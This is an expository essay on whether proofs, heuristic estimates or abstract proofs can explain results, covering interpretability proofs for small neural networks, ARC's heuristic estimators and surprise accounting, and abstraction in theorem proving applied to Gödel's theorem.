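Besides attention, the network has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer whose units add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how this layer produces the values the procedure needs. Another group described the layer by running it on every input, which is easy with 12,769 pairs of numbers but gives no compression. The 2024 paper instead interprets the layer as carrying out numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces.

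The best evidence that proofs can decide between explanations comes from networks that combine two elements of a group, such as two rotations of a solid. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offers a new account of these networks, based on symmetries they preserve, and turns both this account and earlier ones into proofs about the same networks. The new account gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs, which supports the paper's claim that the earlier accounts did not fully explain the networks. This is a more convincing use of the method than the original experiment, because the accounts were real rivals and the proofs gave a reason to prefer one.

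In all this work, people had to write a new proof for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this in principle. A crosscoder is a second network that describes what happens in every layer of the first as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. To build a proof, we calculate how accurate the first network would be if this description were exact, then bound the description's error. The proof can be shorter than a brute-force one if there are fewer features than inputs and we can treat each feature separately. When several features affect the same unit of an MLP, their interaction adds to the error.

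The researchers tried this on a small language model that writes simple stories. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total input from features to a unit. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder still described the network almost as accurately. The researchers also gave each unit in one layer only its strongest feature. With moderate training against interactions, this kept 63 per cent of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder.

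*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports useful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model, because the errors were too large. It therefore presents the measure of interaction as its main contribution, and the proof as a method that is not yet practical for large models.

### Is proof too strict a standard?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the original project, thinks the standard is too strict. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* welcomes the finding that shorter proofs explain more, but argues that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways unrelated to why it succeeds. ARC prefers to estimate the errors, and reports that for the same small networks its estimates come much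 closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do.

Gross and colleagues reply that proofs are difficult for the same reasons that networks are difficult to understand. They do not claim to know how to interpret large networks. They take a poor bound from a proof as a sign that something in the network remains unexplained, and they expect the bounds to improve as interpretability does.

I find this reply only partly convincing. It fits the copying step, where they could neither shorten the proof nor say in detail how the network copies. It fits the noise less well. Gross told AXRP that he thinks the network performs better if one keeps only the main pattern in its attention scores. Someone who knows the pattern and ignores the noise therefore seems to understand why the network succeeds. That person lacks a guarantee that the noise never matters, which is valuable but not the same as an explanation.

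A stronger reply is that proofs are hard to fake. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross argues that we would need formal proof to trust a system that discovered explanations automatically. OpenAI once used a language model to describe what the units in another model do, and Gross points out that it is hard to say how far we should trust those descriptions. If a system produced a proof instead, we could check it and grade it by its length and its bound without having to trust the system. A looser standard would need some other protection against explanations that only look good.

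This makes proof a good test of whether an account is correct, but a short proof can still be unilluminating. Checking nine pairs of remainders is a very short proof that √2 is irrational, but it leaves most readers wondering why it works. Comparing lengths is more informative when a proof has to cover many cases. In the keypad theorem, sixteen divisions take little more space than the algebra, but if we include every evenly spaced set of three digits, the list of divisions grows and the algebra stays the same. For the networks, a brute-force proof is so long that a much shorter one has to use some general fact about how they work.

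Gross also said in 2025 that he had not yet met any fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks. One option is to retrain networks so that they contain less noise. Where noise in one part comes from something useful in another, he suggests rearranging the network so that the parts systematically avoid interfering with each other, not just on average.

He is also open to a compromise in which we prove what we can about the parts of a network with a clear structure and use sampling or estimates for the rest. He started with proofs because mathematicians already know what counts as a proof and how to combine proofs without assuming that different errors are independent. The compromise gives up some of that security, and we would need to know when we can reasonably assume that errors are independent.

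## The view that an explanation is an estimate open to revision

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that an explanation can be a best guess instead of a guarantee. We start by assuming that the parts of a problem are unrelated, and we revise the estimate whenever someone points out a connection. ARC calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation.

Proofs gave loose bounds for small networks, and ARC sees this as an example of how hard it generally is to prove that something has no structure.

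### Why proof may be too strict

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) estimate how many prime numbers lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion and e is about 2.718. Each number in this range has more than 400 million digits. The prime number theorem implies that roughly one in a billion numbers of this size is prime. The range contains a trillion whole numbers, so we should expect about 1,000 primes, and it would be astonishing to find fewer than 500 or more than 2,000. But proving that the count lies between those limits might require testing the numbers one by one, which no computer could finish.

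ARC lists other claims that seem to hold only because nothing prevents them. One is that π is normal, which means that every string of digits appears in it as often as in a random sequence. Another is the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. If we treat the numbers along the way as even or odd at random, two halvings follow each tripling on average, so the numbers should tend to shrink. ARC also mentions cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data, and the spread of a gas across a room.

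AI systems proved many old conjectures in 2026, so some of these examples may be out of date. ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, describes the full Collatz conjecture as still open, beside a September 2026 manuscript on the weaker claim that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. Cook (2026), in *Irrationality exponent of π*, reports that OpenAI proved a result about how closely fractions can approximate π. This result does not settle how often each digit appears, and the normality of π seems to be open too. Samora (2026), in *The Afterlife of Pi*, reproduces a picture of a walk steered by the first 100 billion digits of π, but no finite number of digits could settle the question. The examples of hash functions and gases are too general for one theorem to decide.

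According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, and no paper explains them. It does not settle the example about e^N, because the hypothesis allows an error far greater than 1,000 for numbers that large.

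Christiano and colleagues suspect that many true statements have no proof. Suppose that a complicated function f gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no apparent pattern. Consider the claim that, for every N above 100, more than one per cent of the first N values are 1s. The claim could be false only if f had some hidden pattern, but a proof of the claim would also have to use a pattern. If f has none, the claim is almost certainly true and nobody can prove it. This argument does not depend on how good mathematicians or AI systems become at finding proofs.

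### Counting twin primes

Number theorists have long made estimates of this kind. Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published one for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, and Terence Tao described the general approach in 2012. The goal of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) is a single framework for a very large class of such arguments.

The basic rule is the presumption of independence. If we have estimated the probabilities of two events but know nothing about how the events are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. Likewise, if we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y.

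Christiano and colleagues illustrate the rule with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. It was apparently still open in September 2026, when *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) described a contest over a related record.

A simple estimate of the number of twin prime pairs below one million treats "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent. A number close to a million is prime with probability about 1/ln(1,000,000), or 1 in 13.8. Under independence, x and x + 2 would both be prime about once in 191 cases, which gives 5,239 pairs. The true count is 8,169, so this estimate is 36 per cent too low.

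Part of the error arises because smaller numbers are more often prime. If we use 1/ln(x) for each number x instead of the value for a million throughout, the estimate rises to 6,247.

The rest of the error comes from the assumption of independence. Every prime above 2 is odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2, which makes x + 2 twice as likely to be prime as a number chosen at random. We should therefore double the estimate.

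Divisibility by 3 works the other way. If the two numbers were independent, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In fact, neither is a multiple of 3 only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which happens a third of the time. We should multiply the estimate by 1/3 ÷ 4/9, which is 3/4. The same reasoning for any larger prime p gives the factor

(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²,

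which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The factors soon get very close to 1, and together they multiply the original estimate by about 1.32.

| Corrections included | With 1/ln(1,000,000) throughout | With 1/ln(x) for each x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,239 | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 10,478 | 12,494 |
| By 2 and 3 | 7,859 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 7,368 | 8,785 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 7,163 | 8,541 |
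| By every prime | 6,917 | 8,248 |
| True count | 8,169 | 8,169 |

The best estimate is within one per cent of the truth. Christiano and colleagues use the cruder density because they are interested in very large numbers, for which the values in the two columns are closer together.

An estimate like this can be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the uncorrected method predicts about one pair of twin primes, but there are four.

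An estimate can also be wrong because we have missed a connection. Suppose we apply the same method to pairs of consecutive numbers, x and x + 1. The first estimate is again 5,239 pairs of primes below a million, and the method gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted for the uncertainty due to chance, but not for the possibility that whether x is prime is related to whether x + 1 is.

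Sometimes the missing connection is harder to see. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but only about three with a and b up to a million. A search finds none. That alone would not be very strange, since the estimated chance of finding none is about 5 per cent. But mathematicians found a formula that turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

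The simple estimate was more accurate than Leonhard Euler's conjecture about a similar equation. In 1769, Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, but very rare ones. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

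In these examples, a person decides which connections matter and how to combine them. Christiano and colleagues would like a program to combine them by fixed rules. Such a program, called a heuristic estimator, takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Like a proof checker, it does not search for arguments itself. Unlike a proof checker, which cannot establish a claim without a complete proof, it always returns a number.

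The 2024 paper gives a simple example, the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before we calculate any of the twenty digits, the best guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the total is 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The second is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once we have calculated all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true total, 78.

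Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to have six properties:

- If the quantity is a fixed number, the estimate is that number.
- The estimate for a sum such as 2X + 3Y is twice the estimate for X plus three times the estimate for Y.
- Given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is never negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
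- Repeating the arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate for XY is the product of the separate estimates.

Some natural ways to estimate a quantity give inconsistent results. One is to take the midpoint of the range we can prove for it. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that we can prove nothing more about them. The midpoint for AB is 1/2, and so are the midpoints for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so the four estimates add up to 2. But the four products must add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the others equal 0.

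A more serious candidate, which Christiano and colleagues call cumulant propagation, keeps track of selected connections between quantities and treats the others as zero. It has every property except respect for proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have an average of 0, that their squares each have an average of 1, and that XY and YZ each have an average of 0.9. If nobody has worked out the average of XZ, the method takes it to be 0. The estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

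1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square is never negative. X and Z are both closely connected to Y, so they are probably connected to each other. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, for XZ gives a sensible estimate of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues can make this kind of repair in simple cases, but they did not find an efficient way to do it in general.

They deliberately do not require that a valid argument always improves the estimate. In the right-hand column for twin primes, the correction for 2 is valid but moves the estimate from 6,247 to 12,494, much further from the truth. Someone can therefore mislead an estimator with true statements. If they submit only the nine square roots whose sixth digit is 5 or more, the estimate for the total of the digits rises from 90 to 109.5, when the true total is 78. A heuristic estimate is therefore trustworthy only if nobody selected the arguments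 to push it in one direction, whereas a valid proof settles a claim no matter who chose the steps.

### Errors that cannot be predicted

The six properties do not fully determine what a reasonable estimator would do. The 2024 paper proposes a further principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If we expect the next calculation to raise our estimate, we should raise it now.

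The law of iterated expectations is the version of this principle in probability theory. It states that your best guess about what you will estimate after learning more is your present estimate. Christiano and colleagues write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and they ask that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π contains all the arguments in Π′. In the example of the square roots, the estimate after the first calculation is 90.5. At that point, the best guess about the estimate after the second calculation should also be 90.5, even though it will turn out to be 90. A stronger condition, error orthogonality, requires that no estimate from the same arguments, or from some of them, should help to predict the error.

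These conditions are attractive but hard to use. A programmer could satisfy the first with a special rule that returns the present estimate whenever the question is about a later estimate, without making the estimator any more reasonable. The conditions also refer to the estimator's own program, so they don't help much in working out what it should return for a simple quantity.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a condition on actual errors, which they call accuracy. Over a large collection of similar problems, it requires the errors to average zero and to be uncorrelated with certain easily calculated predictors. Suppose each problem is to estimate 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with an average of 0. The estimate 3c₂ has an average error of 0. But the error in each case is 2c₁, which anyone who knows c₁ can predict, so the estimate is not accurate with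 respect to c₁.

They rejected accuracy after two test cases. One was to estimate the average product of several related random quantities. They proved that even finding the right weights for combining simple partial estimates can be as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient method.

The other case concerned the permanent of a grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids it becomes extremely hard to calculate, so estimates are useful. One estimate uses the sums of the rows, another uses the sums of the columns, and a third uses the sum of the whole grid. For the small grid they are

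R = (a + b)(c + d)/2, C = (a + c)(b + d)/2 and M = (a + b + c + d)²/8.

If the entries are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the accurate way to combine R, C and M with fixed weights is 0.8R + 0.8C − 0.4M. If a is 40 and the other three entries are 1, the permanent is 41, but this combination gives about −27, even though a grid of positive numbers must have a positive permanent. The combination RC/M is always positive for such grids and has a natural justification from the presumption of independence, but it is not accurate in the required sense.

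Accuracy therefore excludes an estimate that seems reasonable and requires one that does not. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy is unlikely to be the right way to make their principle exact, and left open what would be. The view still has no definition of a valid heuristic argument comparable to the precise definition of a valid formal proof.

### Surprise accounting

ARC also needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Gross and colleagues had no fixed rate of exchange between a proof's length and its bound. ARC's surprise accounting puts both sides of the trade in the same unit, the bit. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The rule is

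total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An explanation is better when the total of two parts is lower. The first part counts how often something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the result still seems once we accept the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed into two halves, each with seven gates, and a final gate combines the halves. An AND gate gives TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate gives TRUE if at least one is. Some connections have NOT gates, which swap TRUE and FALSE. The circuit looks random, yet it gives TRUE for every input anyone tries.

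Eight inputs have 2⁸, or 256, combinations. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin toss, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Next we notice that the final gate is an OR gate, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The 256 combinations therefore take 106.25 bits, and adding the 1 bit for the gate brings the total to 107.25.

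The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two partners has a NOT gate, and in every later layer either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so noticing the pattern adds 15 bits to the total. Because of the pattern, the two halves tend to give different values. This tendency weakens by half at each layer, but it still raises the chance of TRUE at the final gate from 75 to about 78 per cent. The remaining surprise is 91.17 bits and the total is 107.17, only slightly lower than without the pattern.

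Finally, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and an AND gate wherever the top half has an OR gate. This takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it makes the bottom half the exact negation of the top. For example, if the top half were "p and q", the bottom half would be "not p or not q", which is true exactly when "p and q" is false. For every input, one of the two halves is TRUE, so the final OR gate must give TRUE.

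| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total | A proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 | No |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | No |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | No |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 | Yes |

Only the last explanation is a proof. Running the circuit on all 256 combinations would also be a proof, but a poor explanation, because each result would be as surprising as before.

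ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then making the bottom half its negation, which fixed 23 choices that could have gone either way. That number equals the total surprise of the last explanation, so we have no reason to look for a better one. In other cases the best explanation may not be a proof. If the circuit were a good hash function, for example, the best we could do would probably be to treat its output as random.

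Under surprise accounting, the algebraic proof also explains the keypad theorem better than the sixteen divisions do, as expected. A random number has a 1 in 37 chance of being a multiple of 37, so each result carries about 5.2 bits of surprise, and all sixteen carry about 83. Doing the divisions does not reduce this total, because each one just happens to leave no remainder. The algebraic proof leaves only two such facts, that 37 divides 111,111 and 12,210. These carry about 10 bits, plus some for noticing that the digits are evenly spaced.

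The method does less well with the proof that √2 is irrational by remainders on division by 3. Eight of the nine pairs of remainders have to fail to match. If each has a two in three chance of failing, the total comes to less than 5 bits, which is very low for an argument that explains so little. The figures for both theorems also depend on judgements about what counts as a coincidence, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they did not know how to measure the surprise of an argument in general.

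### What takes the place of checking

We can test a proof sketch by filling its gaps, and a proof in a simpler theory by mapping it back to the ground theory. We can't test the argument about twin primes in either way, because there is no full proof to recover. If the primes contain no further structure that matters, there may be nothing to add to the argument and no way to prove that nothing is missing.

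We can still check part of a heuristic argument in the ordinary way. In Christiano and colleagues' examples, every step except the presumption of independence is strict deduction. A proof assistant could verify, for instance, that the correction for 3 is 3/4, but not that we have included every correction that matters.

We can also compare the estimate with the facts, as with the 8,169 twin prime pairs below a million. ARC's later matching sampling principle makes a similar comparison for neural networks. But Christiano and colleagues distinguish evidence that a claim is true from a reason why it is. If a circuit gives TRUE for 1,000 random inputs, we have excellent evidence that it nearly always does, better than any heuristic argument could provide. We still don't know why, because an explanation has to start from how the circuit works, and we could run the same test on a version that someone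 had deliberately made unintelligible.

This seems right, and it answers the complaint that an estimate is only a guess. Certainty cannot be what makes a proof explanatory, since the sixteen divisions are as certain as the algebra. An uncertain argument could therefore still show which features of a problem produce the result. Christiano and colleagues think that if there are infinitely many twin primes, the reason is probably just the one the estimate gives, and that we should not necessarily expect a deeper one.

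The remaining way to check an estimate is to keep looking for missed structure. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator whose answer hardly changes with further arguments once it has been given a good one. They expect this to hold for twin primes, because a large revision would astonish number theorists. But nobody can finish looking for missed structure, so confidence in the estimate depends partly on how hard people have looked.

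This view also depends on whether there is always an explanation to find. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than 1. The presumption of independence does not explain this, and a heuristic explanation came only many decades later. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that every true general statement likewise has some heuristic argument that makes it plausible. If they are wrong, some patterns are pure coincidence and have no explanation.

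Their evidence is encouraging but informal. In a random sample from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three-quarters of the conjectures. As they point out, without a formal definition they could not rule out their own bias or measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions. The estimate for consecutive primes, for example, would have looked just as convincing to someone who had not noticed that every second number is even.

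## Whether a proof in a false or inconsistent theory can explain anything

The estimate for consecutive primes went wrong because it overlooked a connection. A proof in a simplified theory can also go wrong, because whoever simplified the theory ignored a difference. This can make the theory false or even inconsistent, and in an inconsistent theory every statement has a proof. Giunchiglia and Walsh's outline of a proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem is in an inconsistent theory, yet it still reads like an explanation.

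### How simplifying creates contradictions

Suppose the only axiom of the ground theory is "P(a) and not P(b)", which might mean that door a is open and door b is not. One common kind of abstraction drops a predicate's arguments, the names of the things it applies to. The axiom then becomes "P and not P", which is a contradiction.

Merging several predicates into one can have the same effect. Tenenberg (1987) studied such abstractions in *Preserving Consistency Across Abstraction Mappings*. If "container" replaces both "bottle" and "box", the axiom "a is a bottle and not a box" becomes "a is a container and not a container".

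The same thing happens when we merge objects. In an example from Struss (1993), an abstraction turns two different positive numbers into the single symbol "+", so the statement that they are unequal becomes "+ is not equal to +".

ABSTRIPS, the planner that sets preconditions aside, can also produce contradictory descriptions of the world. Nils Nilsson's 1980 textbook on artificial intelligence gives an example in which block A is on block C and C is on A. Giunchiglia and Walsh observe that in all these cases the detail that looked irrelevant had kept the theory consistent.

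### False proofs and inconsistent theories

An abstract proof can fail to map back even when the abstract theory is consistent. The robot's plan to go through the door is a false proof of this kind if the only switch for the door is in room B. The abstract theory in that example is too permissive about doors, but we still cannot prove in it, for instance, that the door was open at the start.

We can prove any goal in an inconsistent abstract theory by the reasoning we used earlier to prove "7 is even" from 0 = 1. Such a proof looks the same whatever the goal is, so we learn nothing about the goal from it. It also never maps back to a ground proof, because the ground theory does not contain the contradiction.

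In 1989 Giunchiglia and Walsh treated these two problems as one and credited Plaisted with naming it. In 1992 they corrected this and called the two problems unrelated. That slightly overstates the difference, since exploiting a contradiction is one way to produce a false proof. The distinction still matters for explanation, because we at least learn from the robot's failed plan that the robot could reach room B if the door were open, but we learn nothing similar from a proof that exploits a contradiction.

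### Why nobody can guarantee consistency in advance

Ideally, a theorem prover would come with an abstraction that turns every consistent set of axioms into another consistent set. Giunchiglia and Walsh proved that this is impossible for almost all the TI abstractions in use, which are the ones that turn every ground theorem into an abstract theorem. Their result rests on four assumptions:

- Both theories use "not" in the ordinary way, so a statement is provable if and only if adding its negation would make the theory inconsistent.
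- The abstraction translates "not A" as the negation of its translation of A.
- The abstraction is TI whatever axioms the ground theory has.
- For at least one set of axioms, some statement is not a ground theorem although its translation is an abstract theorem.

The last assumption holds for nearly every abstraction that makes a theory simpler. If all four assumptions hold, the abstraction makes some consistent set of ground axioms inconsistent.

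The proof starts with the axioms mentioned in the last assumption. Let A be the statement that has no ground proof, and let A′ be its translation, which has an abstract proof. If the abstract theory is already inconsistent, there is nothing left to show. Otherwise, we add "not A" to the ground axioms. The ground theory remains consistent, because A was not provable in it. But the abstract theory gains the axiom "not A′" and still contains the proof of A′, so it is now inconsistent.

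In the example with bottles and boxes, A is the statement "a is a box". Adding "a is not a box" leaves the ground theory consistent, but in the abstract theory it becomes "a is not a container", which contradicts the translation of "a is a bottle".

The proof also shows why stronger abstractions are riskier. The more details an abstraction leaves out, the more statements are provable only in the abstract theory, and the negation of any one of them can cause a contradiction.

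Changing the treatment of "and", "or" and "not" is unlikely to solve the problem. Giunchiglia and Walsh give the example of an abstraction from the General Problem Solver, an early AI program. The abstraction turns both "p and q" and "p or q" into the pair (p, q). In ordinary logic we can infer "p or q" from p, and q from "p and q". After the translation, we can infer (p, q) from p, and then q from (p, q), whatever q is.

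The theorem allows some abstract theories to be consistent, and for a fixed set of axioms we may be able to prove that a particular abstraction is safe. Giunchiglia and Walsh doubt that this is often worth the effort, since the best abstraction usually depends on the goal. But someone explaining one theorem has only one goal and one set of axioms to consider. This inconsistency result is therefore a greater obstacle to designing a general theorem prover than to explaining a particular theorem.

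### Does the contradiction do any harm?

Nilsson accepted that his planner might produce a contradictory description of the world, but wrote that "this causes no problems". Tenenberg objected in 1988 that after such a contradiction "there are no constraints on the future choice of actions". For example, a planner whose description can include both A on C and C on A can accept a plan for reaching that impossible arrangement.

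Giunchiglia and Walsh think each of them is right about some cases. A program has limited time and derives only a few of the statements that follow from its axioms, so much of its reasoning may not involve the contradiction. The risk is especially small if the program uses the abstract proof only as a rough guide. In Nilsson's example, the planner does little reasoning in the abstract theory and does not simplify it further.

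A program that reasons more freely may waste so much time on false proofs that it would do better without abstraction. The problem is worse for resolution provers because they search for contradictions. If the axioms already contradict one another, such a prover can succeed with any goal, and its success doesn't show whether the goal played any part in the proof.

Giunchiglia and Walsh conclude that an inconsistency is always a sign that something has gone wrong, but that whether to worry about it should depend on the case and be decided while the program is running. For explanation, too, it seems better to judge the particular proof than the whole theory, since a proof in an inconsistent theory need not rely on the inconsistency.

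### A contradictory outline of Gödel's theorem

The outline of Gödel's theorem is a good test because its contradiction is easy to see. The theorem states that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic. In the 30-step version that Bundy's abstraction produces, line 15 states that "not d" is unprovable, and line 27 states that "not d" is provable.

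The ground proof relies on Gödel's method of giving every proof a number, so that statements about numbers can also express facts about proofs. With this method, he constructed a statement G that in effect means "no number is the number of a proof of G". For each particular number, G has an instance, such as "5 is not the number of a proof of G". The main steps that Giunchiglia and Walsh list are, in words:

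1. Peano arithmetic does not prove G.
2. For an arbitrary number n, it does not prove that n is the number of a proof of G.
3. It does prove that n is not the number of a proof of G.
4. G is true.
5. G is true but not provable.

Step 3 follows from step 2 because Peano arithmetic can settle the question for any particular number. Step 4 follows because n could be any number, so every instance of G is true.

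Bundy's abstraction uses "not d" for both G and its instances, so step 1 becomes "'not d' is not provable" and step 3 becomes "'not d' is provable". The two original steps are compatible in the ground theory, since a theory can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself.

The outline still reads as an explanation because a reader who knows the subject can see that "not d" means different things in different lines, as we do with an ordinary word that has two senses. The outline needs both contradictory lines, since line 15 shows that the statement is unprovable and line 27 leads to the conclusion that it is true. But no step combines them to derive an arbitrary statement. Giunchiglia and Walsh say the inconsistency causes no trouble as long as we are careful not to exploit it.

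However, the outline hides the distinction between G and its instances, which is what allows G to be true but unprovable. Someone who had only the outline would learn that "not d" is provable, and therefore true, and also that it is unprovable. They would see the order of the argument but not how its conclusion could be possible. The outline is a good explanation only for someone who can restore the distinction.

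In a later version of the experiment, Bundy and colleagues proved the related theorem that if a certain theory of arithmetic is ω-consistent (a somewhat stronger condition than consistency), there is a statement it can neither prove nor refute. The outline has 18 lines and the ground proof has 31. This outline contains no open contradiction, but its axioms allow an empty proof of the same theorem.

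Two of the ground axioms connect proofs with their numbers. Together they imply that w is provable if and only if the theory can prove of some number that it is the number of a proof of w. The abstraction drops w from "is the number of a proof of w", so we can go from "w is provable" to "something has a proof", and from there to "every statement is provable".

To start this chain, we need only one provable statement. The axiom about Gödel's special statement supplies one, because the abstraction turns it into "'d if and only if d' is provable". The theory of arithmetic therefore proves everything, so it is not ω-consistent. The theorem begins "if the theory is ω-consistent", so it is now trivially true because its condition is never met. This proof is shorter than the published outline and contains nothing of Gödel's idea.

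The outline by Bundy and colleagues avoids this shortcut. It uses only five of the abstract axioms, not including the one about "d if and only if d". These five are consistent with each other and with the assumption of ω-consistency, since they would all be true if the theory of arithmetic proved nothing. The automatic prover OTTER, which failed on the ground version, proved the abstract theorem in 0.14 seconds from the full set of axioms and in 0.09 seconds from the five. The second result is more informative because the shortcut was not available.

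Bundy and colleagues still had to turn the outline into a proof. Their proof checker treats the mapped-back lines as conjectures, and the user replaces each d in them with a suitable ground statement. In the second half of the proof, for example, d stands for an instance of Gödel's statement in one line and for the general statement two lines later. The replacement made a single step between these lines invalid, and filling the gap took six more steps. One of these used the axiom that, for each number, the theory can either prove or refute the corresponding instance. The abstraction had made this axiom useless.

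This suggests that consistency is the wrong test of whether an abstract proof can explain. The 30-step outline contradicts itself, but it maps back to a real proof. The robot's plan comes from a consistent theory but fails if the switch is on the wrong side of the door. The outline is useful because we can find a ground statement for each of its lines and fill the gaps between them.

Popescu and Traytel (2021), in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, avoid this risk while still leaving unnecessary detail out of the proof. They specify a logic only partly and work out conditions under which the theorems apply to it. They leave details open, whereas Bundy's abstraction treats different things as the same. Their approach cannot lead to a false proof, but it also cannot simplify the argument by ignoring a distinction that the argument needs.

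### Ways to avoid false proofs

Plaisted proposed using several abstractions at once and keeping an abstract proof only if proofs of the same shape exist under all of them. Yamamoto showed that false proofs can pass this test. A simplified version of Yamamoto's example has two axioms: everyone is the same age as themselves, and if Ann is the same age as Bob, then Ann and Bob are in the same class. These axioms do not imply that Ann and Bob are in the same class.

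One abstraction drops the second person from "is the same age as". The axioms become "everyone is the same age" and "if Ann is the same age, then they are in the same class", so we can prove the goal by applying the first axiom to Ann. Another abstraction drops the first person instead, and we can prove the goal by applying the first axiom to Bob. The two proofs have the same shape, but a ground proof would have to apply that axiom to Ann and Bob as if they were one person.

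Yamamoto's solution is to compare both the shapes of the abstract proofs and what they substitute for "everyone". When each abstraction keeps a different argument of a predicate, the substitutions are compatible if and only if a ground proof of the same shape exists. This excludes all false proofs, but Yamamoto warns that it may not reduce the search, because the simplified axioms can combine in more ways than the original ones. It is also a poor way to simplify an explanation, since the abstract proofs together contain about as much information as the ground proof.

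Tenenberg preserved consistency by discarding the axioms that distinguish the merged predicates. Suppose the axioms of the ground theory are that bottles and boxes are shiftable and that bottles are breakable. The abstract theory keeps "containers are shiftable" and drops the axiom about breaking. In this theory, "a is a container" means that a is a bottle or a box, so every abstract theorem is true under that reading.

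However, the abstract theory loses some ground theorems. If a is a bottle, we can prove that a is breakable in the ground theory, but not in the abstract theory. It can also be hard to tell which axioms to discard. Giunchiglia and Walsh point out that in one version of Tenenberg's proposal, this may take an unlimited amount of theorem proving. In another version, the program keeps an axiom only if the axiom obviously does not distinguish between the predicates. The program can always check this, but the abstraction still loses theorems. Jerry Hobbs's proposal for merging objects has the first of these drawbacks, and a similar proposal by Tomasz Imielinski has the second.

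Giunchiglia and Walsh reject abstractions that lose theorems, but the loss seems less serious for explanation than for proof search. To explain a theorem we already have, we need only an abstract theory that keeps that theorem. So an account that is true as it stands may be better than one that covers every theorem but needs careful interpretation.

Their own proposal is a chain of TI abstractions, each ignoring more than the one before. The last should produce a theory so simple that a program can always tell whether it is consistent. If that theory is consistent, every theory earlier in the chain must be too, because a stronger abstraction never makes fewer statements provable. The program can then work back towards the ground theory, using the proof at each level to guide the search at the next.

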